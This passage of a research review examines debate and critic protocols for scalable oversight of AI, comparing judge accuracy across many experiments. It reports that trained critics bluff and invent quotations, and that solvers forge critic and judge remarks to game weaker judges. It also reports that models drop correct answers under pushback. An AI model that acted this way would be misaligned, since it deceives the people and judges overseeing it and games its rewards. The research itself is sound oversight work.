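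The proposal leaves experiments to settle whether real judges are good enough. One concern is that when a debater makes an emotionally convincing point and a weaker one, the judge may keep believing the emotional point even after the opponent shows that the weaker one is misleading. The suggested remedy is to treat one exposed flaw as enough to lose. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the original rules had judges vote automatically against any debater caught in a lie. Under that rule, the best debaters would never lie if lies really are easier to refute than truths. The rule should deter false charges but not insults, because an opponent can't refute a remark that makes no claim.

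The payoffs could also encourage wild accusations. A debater either wins or loses, so one that is already losing has little reason to be careful, much as a losing Go player might start a risky fight. The proposal suggests graded scores as a possible fix, since a gamble that usually backfires would then lower the debater's score on average.

Refuting a charge can also take far more work than making it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the original argument assumed an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. Ordinary debates between language models lack this protection, and a word limit may leave no room to answer a charge that took one sentence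 to make.

The proposal's only experiment tested selective evidence rather than accusations. Two programs each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels from a handwritten image to a simple classifier. With six pixels, the classifier chose the correct digit 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were selected at random. The programs could choose misleading pixels, but they could not misreport their values or comment on each other.

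### Hidden stories and verified quotations

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had two language models defend opposite answers to a question about a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. In each of three rounds, the debaters wrote up to 150 words each at the same time. A program marked their quotations as verified if they matched the story, and the researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations.

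In *consultancy*, the comparison condition, a single adviser with no opponent argued for one answer while the judge asked questions. The adviser defended the wrong answer half the time. LLM judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after consultancy and 48% with no help. The best judge was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story. These models are now old, but the design has influenced most later work.

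Judges became less accurate when the debaters' verified quotations were removed, and more accurate when their arguments were removed. On balance, the arguments helped the wrong side. They included explanations of the quotations as well as criticism of the opponent, and the experiment did not test the two separately.

Besides length and position bias, Khan and colleagues found that their LLM judges were overconfident and sometimes believed unverified quotations despite being told not to. The last of these problems is the most worrying for false criticism, because a debater could invent a quotation to support a false charge.

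The judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and GPT-3.5 Turbo got noticeably worse after that. The debaters could not respond to each other's arguments until the second round, so much of the benefit of debate may have come from hearing two opposing cases rather than from the criticism that followed.

Khan and colleagues warn that their results depend on verified evidence. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge couldn't tell. Judges also need verified evidence to assess charges against a rival. The quotation checker can show whether a debater made up a passage, but not whether the debater took a real one out of context.

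### Debates with nothing hidden

When a text is hidden from the judge, debaters can help by showing it passages it hasn't read. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate still helps when the judge sees everything but is less capable than the debaters. They used nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. In three of the sets, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't read, and in the other six nothing was hidden.

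Debate beat consultancy on every set, but consultancy is a weak comparison because its adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when there was a hidden article but otherwise gave little or no advantage. The researchers suggest that training prepares models to answer questions rather than to judge arguments, so a judge might not use a debate well even when it contains a decisive point.

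In another version, the adviser chose which answer to defend. The judge found the adviser equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made the judge accept the chosen answer less often. The judge's accuracy fell a little when that answer was right and rose a lot when it was wrong. The opponent helped more than simply making the judge stricter would have, but it also led the judge to reject some right answers.

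### A critic that may agree

The opponent in those experiments had to disagree, but Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic choose whether to disagree. A *proposer* solved a problem, and the critic, a copy of the same model, read the solution and agreed or disagreed with it. Both then spoke in two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

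The tasks were 976 programming problems, which hidden tests could mark, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact grid that comes next. The judge could see the whole problem in both kinds of task.

The instructions for the programming problems described the exchange as a collaborative review that both sides could win. A critic would lose if it objected to a solution that the judge found correct, so it had a reason not to attack good work. Auto-Arena's candidates, by contrast, had to criticise every answer. The results are therefore better evidence about honest criticism than about attacks by a rival.

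Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1. For wrong answers, F1 combines precision P, the share of the judge's rejections that were correct, and recall R, the share of wrong answers that it rejected:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for right answers. Unlike plain accuracy, it penalises a judge that accepts everything. The larger Qwen model solved 73.7% of the programming problems, so a judge that accepted all its solutions would have 73.7% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.42.

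The table compares debate with consultancy. The error rates are percentages of all solutions, with consultancy before the arrow and debate after it.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, in points | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 | 16.0 → 8.7 | 3.5 → 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 18.3 → 8.3 | 0.8 → 0.0 |
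| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 27.7 → 18.5 | 2.5 → 0.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 | 13.5 → 13.5 | 4.6 → 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 13.3 → 14.9 | 10.3 → 7.5 |

Debate helped three pairings and made no clear difference to the other two. In those three, the judges accepted far fewer wrong solutions without rejecting more right ones. For the larger Qwen pairing, the published rates imply that the judge rejected about 39% of wrong solutions in consultancy and 67% in debate, and just under 5% of right ones in both. Discriminability (d′) therefore rose from about 1.4 to 2.1. The judge also became somewhat stricter, but most of the improvement came from being better able to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

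Macro-F1 can overstate the performance of a judge that divides its verdicts more evenly. To check for this, the researchers later averaged the judge's accuracy on right solutions with its accuracy on wrong ones, and the three pairings still gained 13 to 14 points.

A critic can also help by agreeing. When Opus 4.5 judged solutions on their own, it rejected many correct ones. Adding the critic's opening raised its acceptance of correct solutions by 33.3 points and of wrong ones by 8.5. In that pairing, the critic's approval changed the judge's decisions more than its objections did.

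The gain from debate depended on how well the judge did without the critic. The Qwen judge's original prompt told it to distrust the proposer's defence and test the code itself. Removing these and related instructions improved the judge's performance in consultancy and cut the advantage of debate to 7.3 points. Also using the larger Qwen model as the judge cut it to 1.9 points, which could be chance. Scores in debate hardly changed, so the advantage shrank because the judge did better without the critic.

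Elasky and colleagues also tried giving the Qwen judges a second proposer, which wrote and defended its own solution. This made no clear difference to the larger pairing and lowered the smaller one's macro-F1 by 5.6 points, so having more to read does not explain the gain from criticism. Auto-Arena's battles left open whether extra answers or criticism improved the rankings, but in this experiment it was the criticism that helped.

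### Charges to check and testimony to repeat

Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. Neither condition held in the two pairings that did not improve. The critics in those pairings were at most 0.7 points better than the judge working from the solution alone.

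Critics helped their judges when they could notice something the judges would otherwise miss. Every debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, including the two that didn't help their judges, so that ability alone wasn't enough.

To see whether the judges checked the charges, the researchers had Claude Opus review their written verdicts. The table shows how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict:

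| Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and defence | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

In the bottom two rows, the judge checked less when a critic was present. No person verified Claude's labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a fall from 67% to 16% is too large to dismiss.

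One programming problem shows how a judge should check a critic's claim. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The proposer's code accepted any total from n up to a maximum, and a judge that saw only the solution passed it after trying the sample inputs and one trivial case. The critic pointed out that the total can't be lower than 2n − 1. The judge in the debate worked this out for itself, then tried a three-node example that neither side had mentioned and found that the code failed.

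On another problem, the gpt-oss judge rejected a correct criticism. The critic warned that the code failed when n was 0, although it misstated what the code would print. The judge wrongly claimed in a table that the code had a special rule for that case, then declared the critic wrong with 99% confidence. The judge can therefore reject a correct and specific criticism, or accept a false one, because it doesn't look at the answer.

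Critics also objected to correct solutions. The published counts imply that these objections made up about 3% of the Gemini critic's total and 8% of the Opus critic's. On the programming problems, the figures were about 15% for the larger Qwen critic, 17% for gpt-oss and 33% for the smaller Qwen critic. Elasky and colleagues think the tasks explain much of this difference. A false rule has to fit several example grids, while a false account of what some code does can seem plausible to a judge that doesn't run it.

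Later figures from the same project cast some doubt on how much even the better judges checked what the critics said. On the programming problems, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly) was lower when the critic was wrong than when it was right. It fell from 0.88 to 0.47 for the larger Qwen pairing, from 0.90 to 0.56 for gpt-oss, and from 0.78 to 0.52 for the smaller Qwen pairing. Critics make more mistakes on hard problems, which would account for part of the drop. Most of their mistakes were also undeserved approval, so the figures don't isolate the effect of false charges.

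But the larger Qwen judge showed its own checking in almost every correct verdict and still did badly when its critic was wrong. In all three pairings that improved, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's. A judge that copied its critic would produce the same result. Copying works well when the critic is capable and mostly honest, so these experiments can't show how such a judge would treat a critic that deliberately attacks right answers.

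The evidence for the two conditions is also limited because both failed in the same two pairings. In later tests on mathematics, gpt-oss scored 0.746 in debate and 0.682 in consultancy, although it had not gained on programming. It scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, so the critic seems to have done little more than offset the proposer's one-sided defence.

### Why the rebuttals changed little

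A debate with rebuttals did no better than one that stopped after the critic's opening. In the three pairings that improved, the judge reached the same verdict in both versions on 94% to 99% of problems. If the critic's first message identifies a real flaw and the judge checks it, further argument adds little.

Some critics also failed to correct themselves. In one puzzle, the critic claimed that the proposer's grid contained a 7 where it actually had a 6. The proposer quoted the row again, but the critic repeated the claim. In a programming problem, a critic tracing correct code skipped a step that lowered a counter and concluded that the output was wrong. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the trace. The critic's second speech would not have helped a judge that had believed either claim, but the judge could have found the error by checking the proposer's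 reply against the solution.

Rebuttals changed more verdicts in the weakest pairing. The Qwen3-4B judge switched from rejecting to accepting 104 solutions and from accepting to rejecting 28. The proposer's defence made the judge more lenient but did not improve its macro-F1, because many of the newly accepted solutions were wrong.

These results are about using debate to label solutions. A model in training might still learn something from having to answer criticism, even if its answers rarely change the verdict.

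### When a few fact-checks make things worse

A judge that can't check charges itself could get help. A 2026 experiment tested this using three invented worlds, each described in about a page of history and politics. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read the page and debated a question about it, one defending the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one. Each debater made three statements. The judge, which had not seen the page, could query another model about whether the page supported particular claims from the debate, and received "yes", "no" or "not addressed" in reply.

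There were 106 questions and three debates on each. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won:

| Checks allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

For the larger judge, allowing one check raised the number of dishonest wins from 6 to 28 out of 318. The smaller judge's increase from none to one could easily be chance. The result for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates, so it doesn't show that many checks are better than none.

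The researcher read the debates that the judges got right without fact-checks but wrong with them. About 60% of the larger judge's failures began when the fact-checker wrongly rejected an honest claim. In one case, the judge asked whether a group had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text mentioned the payment but no dispute, so the fact-checker should have answered "not addressed". It answered "no", and the judge lost confidence in the honest side.

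In about 80% of its failures, the smaller judge instead confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took this as support for that debater's whole case.

Both mistakes could make attacks more effective. A debater might accuse its rival of a trivial error, such as a misspelt name, and the fact-checker might confirm it. The charge would then carry more weight without being any more relevant to the question. A false report that an honest debater had made something up would do even more damage. The experiment tested neither case, and a better fact-checker would prevent many of the failures. Still, the experiment suggests that a judge needs to choose relevant claims to check, as well as have the means to check them.

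The larger judge's 1.9% error rate without checks is surprisingly low for a model that had no information about the worlds. Perhaps the honest debaters gave more specific details, or the wrong answers were not very plausible. If so, the checks interfered with a method that was already working, and they might help more in debates where the dishonest side is harder to spot.

### Attacking last

A critic that comments on an answer normally speaks last. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested whether the same disagreement is more persuasive as a user's follow-up message than as one of two answers presented for comparison.

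Eight models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, answered multiple-choice questions, and the test used cases in which two models disagreed. The original answer from the model being tested was right in about half of these cases. In the conversational version, a user replied to that answer with the other model's answer. In the judging version, the model being tested saw the question and both answers together and chose the more accurate one.

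Models were more likely to adopt the challenger's answer when a user presented it as a follow-up. Detailed reasoning also made them more likely to adopt it, even when the conclusion was wrong. They changed their answers more readily after casual remarks than after formal critiques, even when the remark gave little or no justification, such as "Are you sure?" followed by the user's preferred answer.

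This is some of the best evidence that expressing doubt without giving reasons can sway a model. The remarks were polite, though, and came from a user, whom models learn to accommodate. Kim and Khashabi did not test whether a rival's insult has the same effect on a judge.

Newer models still sometimes abandon correct answers when challenged. *FIGS* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna 400 mathematical and medical questions and challenged its answers with rebuttals written by a small Llama model. At the strongest level of rebuttal, Luna conceded and changed a correct answer in 37 cases according to one grader and 20 according to another.

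Speaking last does not by itself seem to give an attacker a reliable advantage. In the debates run by Elasky and colleagues, the judge always saw the critic's speech after the proposer's. If speaking last were decisive, adding rebuttals should have led to more rejections. Rebuttals slightly increased rejections for gpt-oss, but in both Qwen pairings they moved more verdicts toward acceptance than toward rejection. The pixel game in *AI safety via debate* did favour the second player, with the honest program winning 90.4% of six-pixel games when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. But that player gained by choosing its evidence after seeing the opponent's.

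The role of the message may therefore matter more than its place in the text. An attack is probably most dangerous when the judge receives it as a new user message after giving a verdict, because the judge may treat it as a request to change that verdict. Putting the answer and the critique in a single prompt, with each labelled as a claim by one party, should reduce that risk. The proposal for debate also suggests having both sides speak at once, or running each debate twice with the order reversed. To test whether a debate has gone on long enough, it suggests asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. The debate is not settled if that opinion still swings toward whoever spoke last.

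## Critics trained to win over a judge

A prompted critic follows its instructions, and losing one debate does not change how it argues in the next. Training, however, makes a critic repeat whatever won votes before. If the judge accepts some false charges, a critic in training will eventually try them and then make them more often.

### Why attacking correct work pays

In the game Kenton and colleagues used, the solver's reward is its share of the judge's eight votes, and the critic's is the remaining share. Neither reward depends on whether the critic told the truth.

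In an invented example, three quarters of the solutions are correct. If the critic confirms a correct solution, the solver gets all eight votes and the critic earns nothing. If the critic makes up a flaw instead, it wins one of the eight votes. When a solution is wrong, the critic points out the real mistake and wins six votes.

| What the critic does | Reward on correct solutions (75%) | Reward on wrong solutions (25%) | Average reward |
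|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms correct work, attacks wrong work | 0 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Attacks everything | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

Making up flaws raises the critic's average reward by half, although the judge rarely accepts them. When a bluff fails, the critic is no worse off, because it would have earned nothing by telling the truth. The judge can't learn that the critic often bluffs, because its weights never change and it has no record of earlier debates. A human judge might come to distrust a critic that kept bluffing.

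The original proposal for debate suggested graded scores to discourage wild accusations. Here they encourage such accusations, because a critic is rewarded for each vote it wins, even if its bluff never wins a majority.

### An early success with assigned sides

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate copies of itself about short stories that the judge could not read. In each debate, one copy had to defend the right answer, and the other had to defend a wrong answer and attack the right one. Each copy gave an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a reply.

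The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had fine-tuned on human verdicts. The ordinary version sided with a lone adviser too often, 72% of the time. The reward for a speech was the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debate.

Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training a lone adviser to persuade the judge produced no such trend.

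Attacks on the opponent seem to have contributed little to debate's advantage over a single adviser. In one comparison, the judge read two one-sided cases from advisers who never saw each other's arguments. This closed most of the accuracy gap. Much of the benefit therefore came from reading both sides.

In a published transcript, two copies of the fully trained model debate why a family is travelling. Both open their replies by claiming that the other side's argument is "based on a misinterpretation" of a character's words. Training could encourage a stock accusation like this, which fits either side of any question, but one transcript can't show how common it was or whether training produced it.

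### Training against a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues let the solver give any answer instead of assigning sides, and the critic then commented on that answer. A single model, in roughly the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both roles with different prompts, so training for either role changed the same weights. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve about 66% of the problems on its own. The solver's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

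The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run where they rewarded the solver for being right. The solver and critic could reason privately at length, but the researchers limited the critic's visible comment to 50, 100 or 150 words.

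| What determined the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). More important in practice, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued with the critic, but fell without one. This matters because a developer who lacks the correct answers can't tell when accuracy peaks and stop training then.

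The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The score fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

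A judge's score can stay stable even when bluffs succeed. If half the answers are wrong, the invented judge from the earlier discussion of discriminability has an MCC of 0.50 with no attack and 0.46 after an attack that makes it reject 20 more right answers in every hundred. The study does not report how often its judge rejected correct solutions, which would show more directly how well the bluffs worked.

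The difference in peak accuracy is also less certain than it looks. It comes from three runs without a critic, four with one and a single run with correct answers. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. A solver that changes more slowly will take longer to learn how to fool a judge, with or without a critic. A run without a critic at the lower rate would have shown how much of the stability came from slower training.

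### What solvers learned without a critic

In the runs without a critic, the solver learned to write the critic's remarks itself. The paper and its prompts call the solver Alice and the critic Bob. Almost a third of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained remarks in the voice of Bob or the judge, and nearly all did by the 60% mark. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

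One problem concerned a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The solver answered 128 and added a passage in which Bob "can't find flaws" and the judge finds the reasoning easy to follow. The judge accepted the answer, but the correct one is 704. The solver had assumed that the last letter would be typed first after lunch, when it could come at any point or already be finished. Instead of disparaging a rival, the solver attributed a concession to him.

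Other models exploit a judge in similar conditions. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), training a small model for a judge's approval raised the judge's acceptance rate from 72% to 94%, while the model's accuracy stayed at about 20%. Rewarding correct answers instead, with the same algorithm and data, raised accuracy slightly and left the judge's leniency almost unchanged. The problem was much smaller when the model wrote out its reasoning and started with higher accuracy.

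Such habits may take hold partly because a judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, while each problem requires different mathematics. Kenton and colleagues suggest this because rewards from an LLM judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from an answer checker. A stock accusation could spread through training in the same way, since it needs little change from one problem to the next.

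They also tried pairwise comparison as a reward. The judge read two separate attempts at a problem and chose the better one, which earned 1 while the other earned 0. The solver learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge read one solution at a time, although they had hoped that a correct solution would make it harder for a wrong one to pass.

The experiment was preliminary, but it fits the results of Jeong and colleagues and Tripathi and colleagues, whose judges were more easily distracted when comparing answers. The solver wrote each solution without seeing the other, so it could not attack the rival solution directly. The researchers did not study these transcripts in detail, so it is unknown whether the solver began to belittle unnamed alternatives.

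### What the critics learned

Without a word limit, the critic's comments grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge favoured length. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues add that the solver's accuracy collapsed in these preliminary runs. They also describe critics writing in bold and capitals and demanding that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

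With a word limit, the critic developed two main habits when facing the standard judge. It pointed out steps the solver had skipped or failed to justify, which often convinced the judge. It also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. These quibbles occasionally won a few votes but rarely a majority. At 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, though the solver's accuracy held up.

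Critics instructed to confirm correct solutions often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and by the end they argued just like critics instructed to attack. This is the result we would expect from the invented numbers, because the prompt affected only how the critics argued at first, while the reward favoured attacks throughout.

Two published examples show the critic at its best and its worst before the standard judge:

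- The solver was looking for the smallest value of a product and used a lower bound that the numbers could not actually reach. In fewer than 100 words, the critic explained that a cubic equation had only one real root at that bound and the problem needed three. The judge confirmed this and rejected the answer.
- The solver correctly found the values of x that put three logarithms in a geometric sequence. The critic announced a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from its prompt, and accused the solver of contradicting itself. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the charge.

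The accusation in the second example is false criticism in perfectly civil language.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its explanation to fewer than 50 words. The critic now relied mainly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and used bold and capitals for emphasis. Most of its valid criticisms concerned copying mistakes. In another version, the solver could reply to the critic, and its replies also became emphatic and accusatory.

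| Set-up | What the researchers measured | What they saw in transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard judge, no critic | Reward rose while accuracy and MCC fell | Solver wrote in the voice of the judge or the critic |
| Standard judge, critic | MCC stable for longer, accuracy held near its peak | Real gaps, quibbles, few concessions late in training |
| Weakened judge, critic | MCC less stable than with the standard judge, but better than with no critic | Invented quotations, false claims of misreading |
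| Weakened judge, critic and reply | Best MCC and accuracy of the weakened-judge runs | The same bluffs, then accusations from the solver |

The last column is weaker evidence because it comes from a partly automated reading of transcripts, and the study gives no count of false charges or of the votes they won. The researchers thought the critic swayed the weakened judge easily, but they did not remove the charges and ask for a second verdict.

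A debate with a reply can contain little of substance. In one, the solver had the right answer to a problem about exponents. The critic named no error but asked the judge to examine the solver's calculus carefully. The solver replied that the criticism was "baseless" and misrepresented its argument, and explained why the calculus was correct. The judge accepted the answer. The solver's charge of misrepresentation was doubtful, because the critic had described the argument fairly accurately.

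### Why accuracy rose anyway

A critic that bluffs can still improve a solver, as long as right solutions survive its attacks more often than wrong ones. The solver learns from differences in reward, so if every solution loses the same number of votes to bluffs, right solutions keep the same advantage over wrong ones.

Harshness alone can even help when a judge is too lenient. In the next table, three invented judges are equally good at telling right solutions from wrong ones (d′ is about 0.6 for each) and differ only in strictness:

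| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Extra votes for being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very lenient | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| Balanced | 62% | 38% | 24 points |
| Very strict | 15% | 5% | 10 points |

If a judge accepts nearly every answer, the solver earns about the same reward whether it is right or wrong. A critic that makes the judge stricter could therefore strengthen the training signal even if it gives the judge no new information. But if the critic wins almost every debate, right and wrong answers again earn similar rewards, which may be why accuracy collapsed without a word limit.

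Kenton and colleagues offer some support for this account. In one experiment with the weakened judge, they instructed both players to mislead. The solver soon stopped following the instruction and went back to solving problems correctly. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors, and the judge kept accepting its claims. The judge performed worse, but the solver's accuracy peaked at about the same level as in an ordinary debate.

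The real critics also found actual errors, so harshness probably isn't the whole explanation. The researchers say they do not fully understand why the critic keeps the judge's performance stable, or why accuracy plateaus below the level achieved with correct answers.

The critic's honesty may hardly matter to a developer who only wants good solutions, because only the solver's first answer is used in deployment. In their post, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case regardless of guilt, and say that a critic can lie and still be doing its job.

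That argument is less reassuring when the same weights are used for both roles. The same post warns that rewarding a model for getting round a user's intentions could teach it that the ends justify the means. A model rewarded for inventing quotations as a critic might also invent them in other tasks, including those where it comments on a competitor. The experiments did not test for this. Separate weights would avoid the problem but double the memory needed.

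### The cost of limits and the difficulty of honest rewards

Word limits stopped the critic from winning through length, but a critic limited to 100 words can name a subtle error and may not have room to explain it to a weaker judge. The limits hinder false charges much less, because a false charge needs no proof if the judge doesn't ask for any. They also didn't make the critic honest, since it still quibbled and invented quotations.

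A more direct remedy would be to reward the critic when the verdict is correct, so that it gains by defending correct solutions and attacking wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues tried this with solutions from a model that stayed fixed during training, using the correct answers to set the reward.

The critic was first rewarded for saying whether each solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. It was then rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. The critic could apparently tell right solutions from wrong ones but struggled to convince the judge.

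The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may change its initial assessment too rarely. The task is also harder than the standard game because the critic has to argue in both directions. In the standard game, it only has to lower the judge's opinion of a solution, either by pointing out a real error or by exploiting a weakness in the judge.

This remedy also requires correct answers, which a developer could instead use to reward the solver directly. It could still be useful if a critic trained on problems with known answers stayed honest on problems without them, but this experiment did not test that.

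### When the judge gave way

In a smaller experiment from 2026, the solver became more accurate, as in the DeepMind study, but the critic learned to use spurious criticism to get correct solutions rejected. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, and in one version its verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps.

The critics in this experiment attacked every solution, repeatedly using emotional language to call it inadequate. When a critic had two turns, it often agreed in the first that the solution looked correct, then condemned it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge also came to reject correct solutions more often, but the change was more gradual.

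This is the clearest sign so far that training can teach a model to disparage a rival's work because the judge rewards it. However, it does not isolate the effect of disparagement, because the critics' language became harsher while their claims became less justified. The results also come from a single random seed, so another run might differ.

Several differences in the set-up could explain why this judge gave way:

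| | DeepMind study | Smaller experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | A model of about the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Similar to a hard school competition | The harder part of an older, easier set |
| Private reasoning | Long | Up to 768 tokens |
| Length of a critique | Up to 50, 100 or 150 words | Up to 768 tokens, or several hundred words |

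Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems. They think this led the other researchers to shorten its reasoning to leave room for improvement. A critic limited to short reasoning may learn a harsh tone more easily than it learns to find real errors. It also has few real errors to find when most solutions are already right.

Critique length may matter just as much, since the DeepMind critic also dominated when it could write at length. The judges also differed, and the smaller experiment used a fairly weak one. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

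The accuracy results fit the explanation based on differences in reward. With the weaker judge, solvers facing a critic were more accurate than solvers rewarded by the judge alone, but less accurate than those rewarded for correct answers. The judge was evidently more likely to accept a correct solution than a wrong one, even when it would probably reject either.

The researchers suggested penalizing the critic when the solver shows that a criticism is spurious, or having both sides make their final statements at once. The penalty would discourage bluffing, which goes unpunished in the DeepMind game. But the judge would have to decide when a criticism was spurious, so a solver might learn to get the critic penalized by making unfair accusations of its own.

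### Selecting critiques instead of training a critic

Training is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a cheaper method to estimate its possible effects. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the chance that each solution was correct. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver or critic wrote several attempts and submitted the one that did best with the judge.

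If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom among N, the probability that it comes out best in n random draws is

P = (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and 10 draws, the top-ranked solution has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% in a single draw. Critiques are ranked in the opposite order, so the best one leaves the judge least convinced by the solution. Increasing the number of draws, n, imitates stronger training without changing the model.

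The 28 problems involved programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, which is a sign of judge hacking. Adding a critic prevented this. The critic's prompt forbade it to concede, so it had to attack every solution, correct or wrong. Its comments still helped, presumably because its attacks lowered the judge's ratings of wrong solutions more.

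Selecting the most damaging critiques brought no significant further gain. A reply from the solver helped on the programming problems and puzzles but hurt on the proofs. In a follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped much more than picking the harshest one. A developer might therefore get most of the benefit of criticism without rewarding critics for doing the most damage.

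Selection can favour a critique that relies on a miscalculation, as one pair of critiques shows. The problem was to find the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a tree, and the solver had guessed a formula from a single example. For a tree with two branches of length one, the formula gives 6, but the true average is 5. One critic calculated 6 and concluded that the formula worked in this case, which left the judge 59% confident in the solution. Another calculated 4 and declared the formula wrong, and the judge's confidence fell to zero.

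Both critics miscalculated. Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample. The formula does fail in that case, but not for the reason the critic gave. Selection favours this critique because its mistake happened to contradict the formula. A judge that did not check the sum would probably have accepted the same mistake in a critique of a correct solution.

False charges can also backfire. Sonnet wrote its critiques without private reasoning and often listed several nonexistent flaws before reaching a real one. The researchers found that the judge then tended to discount the valid criticism too. This can happen even when the judge has no memory of the critic's earlier critiques, because the false and valid charges appear in the same one.

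These results raise the question of whether a critic needs training at all. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that critics with fixed weights were no better than no critic, and concluded that the solver and critic must learn together. The two findings may be compatible, because picking the best of ten attempts puts much less pressure on a judge than a long training run, in which a solver can gradually learn what a fixed critic misses. If fixed critics fail only under that greater pressure, a developer could start with an untrained critic and train it only when the solver begins to exploit what it misses. The critic would then get less practice at bluffing.

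## Models and reward models trained on which answer wins

Critics in debate training learned to bluff because bluffing won votes. A model trained on choices between pairs of answers can learn a similar habit without any debate. If answers that disparage a rival win slightly more often, the model can learn to disparage rivals whose answers it never sees.

### From wins to a reward

Reward models usually learn from such choices through the Bradley–Terry formula introduced earlier, in which r is an answer's score:

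P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

When two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. An answer that leads by 0.1 wins 52.5% of the time, and one that leads by 2 wins 88% of the time.

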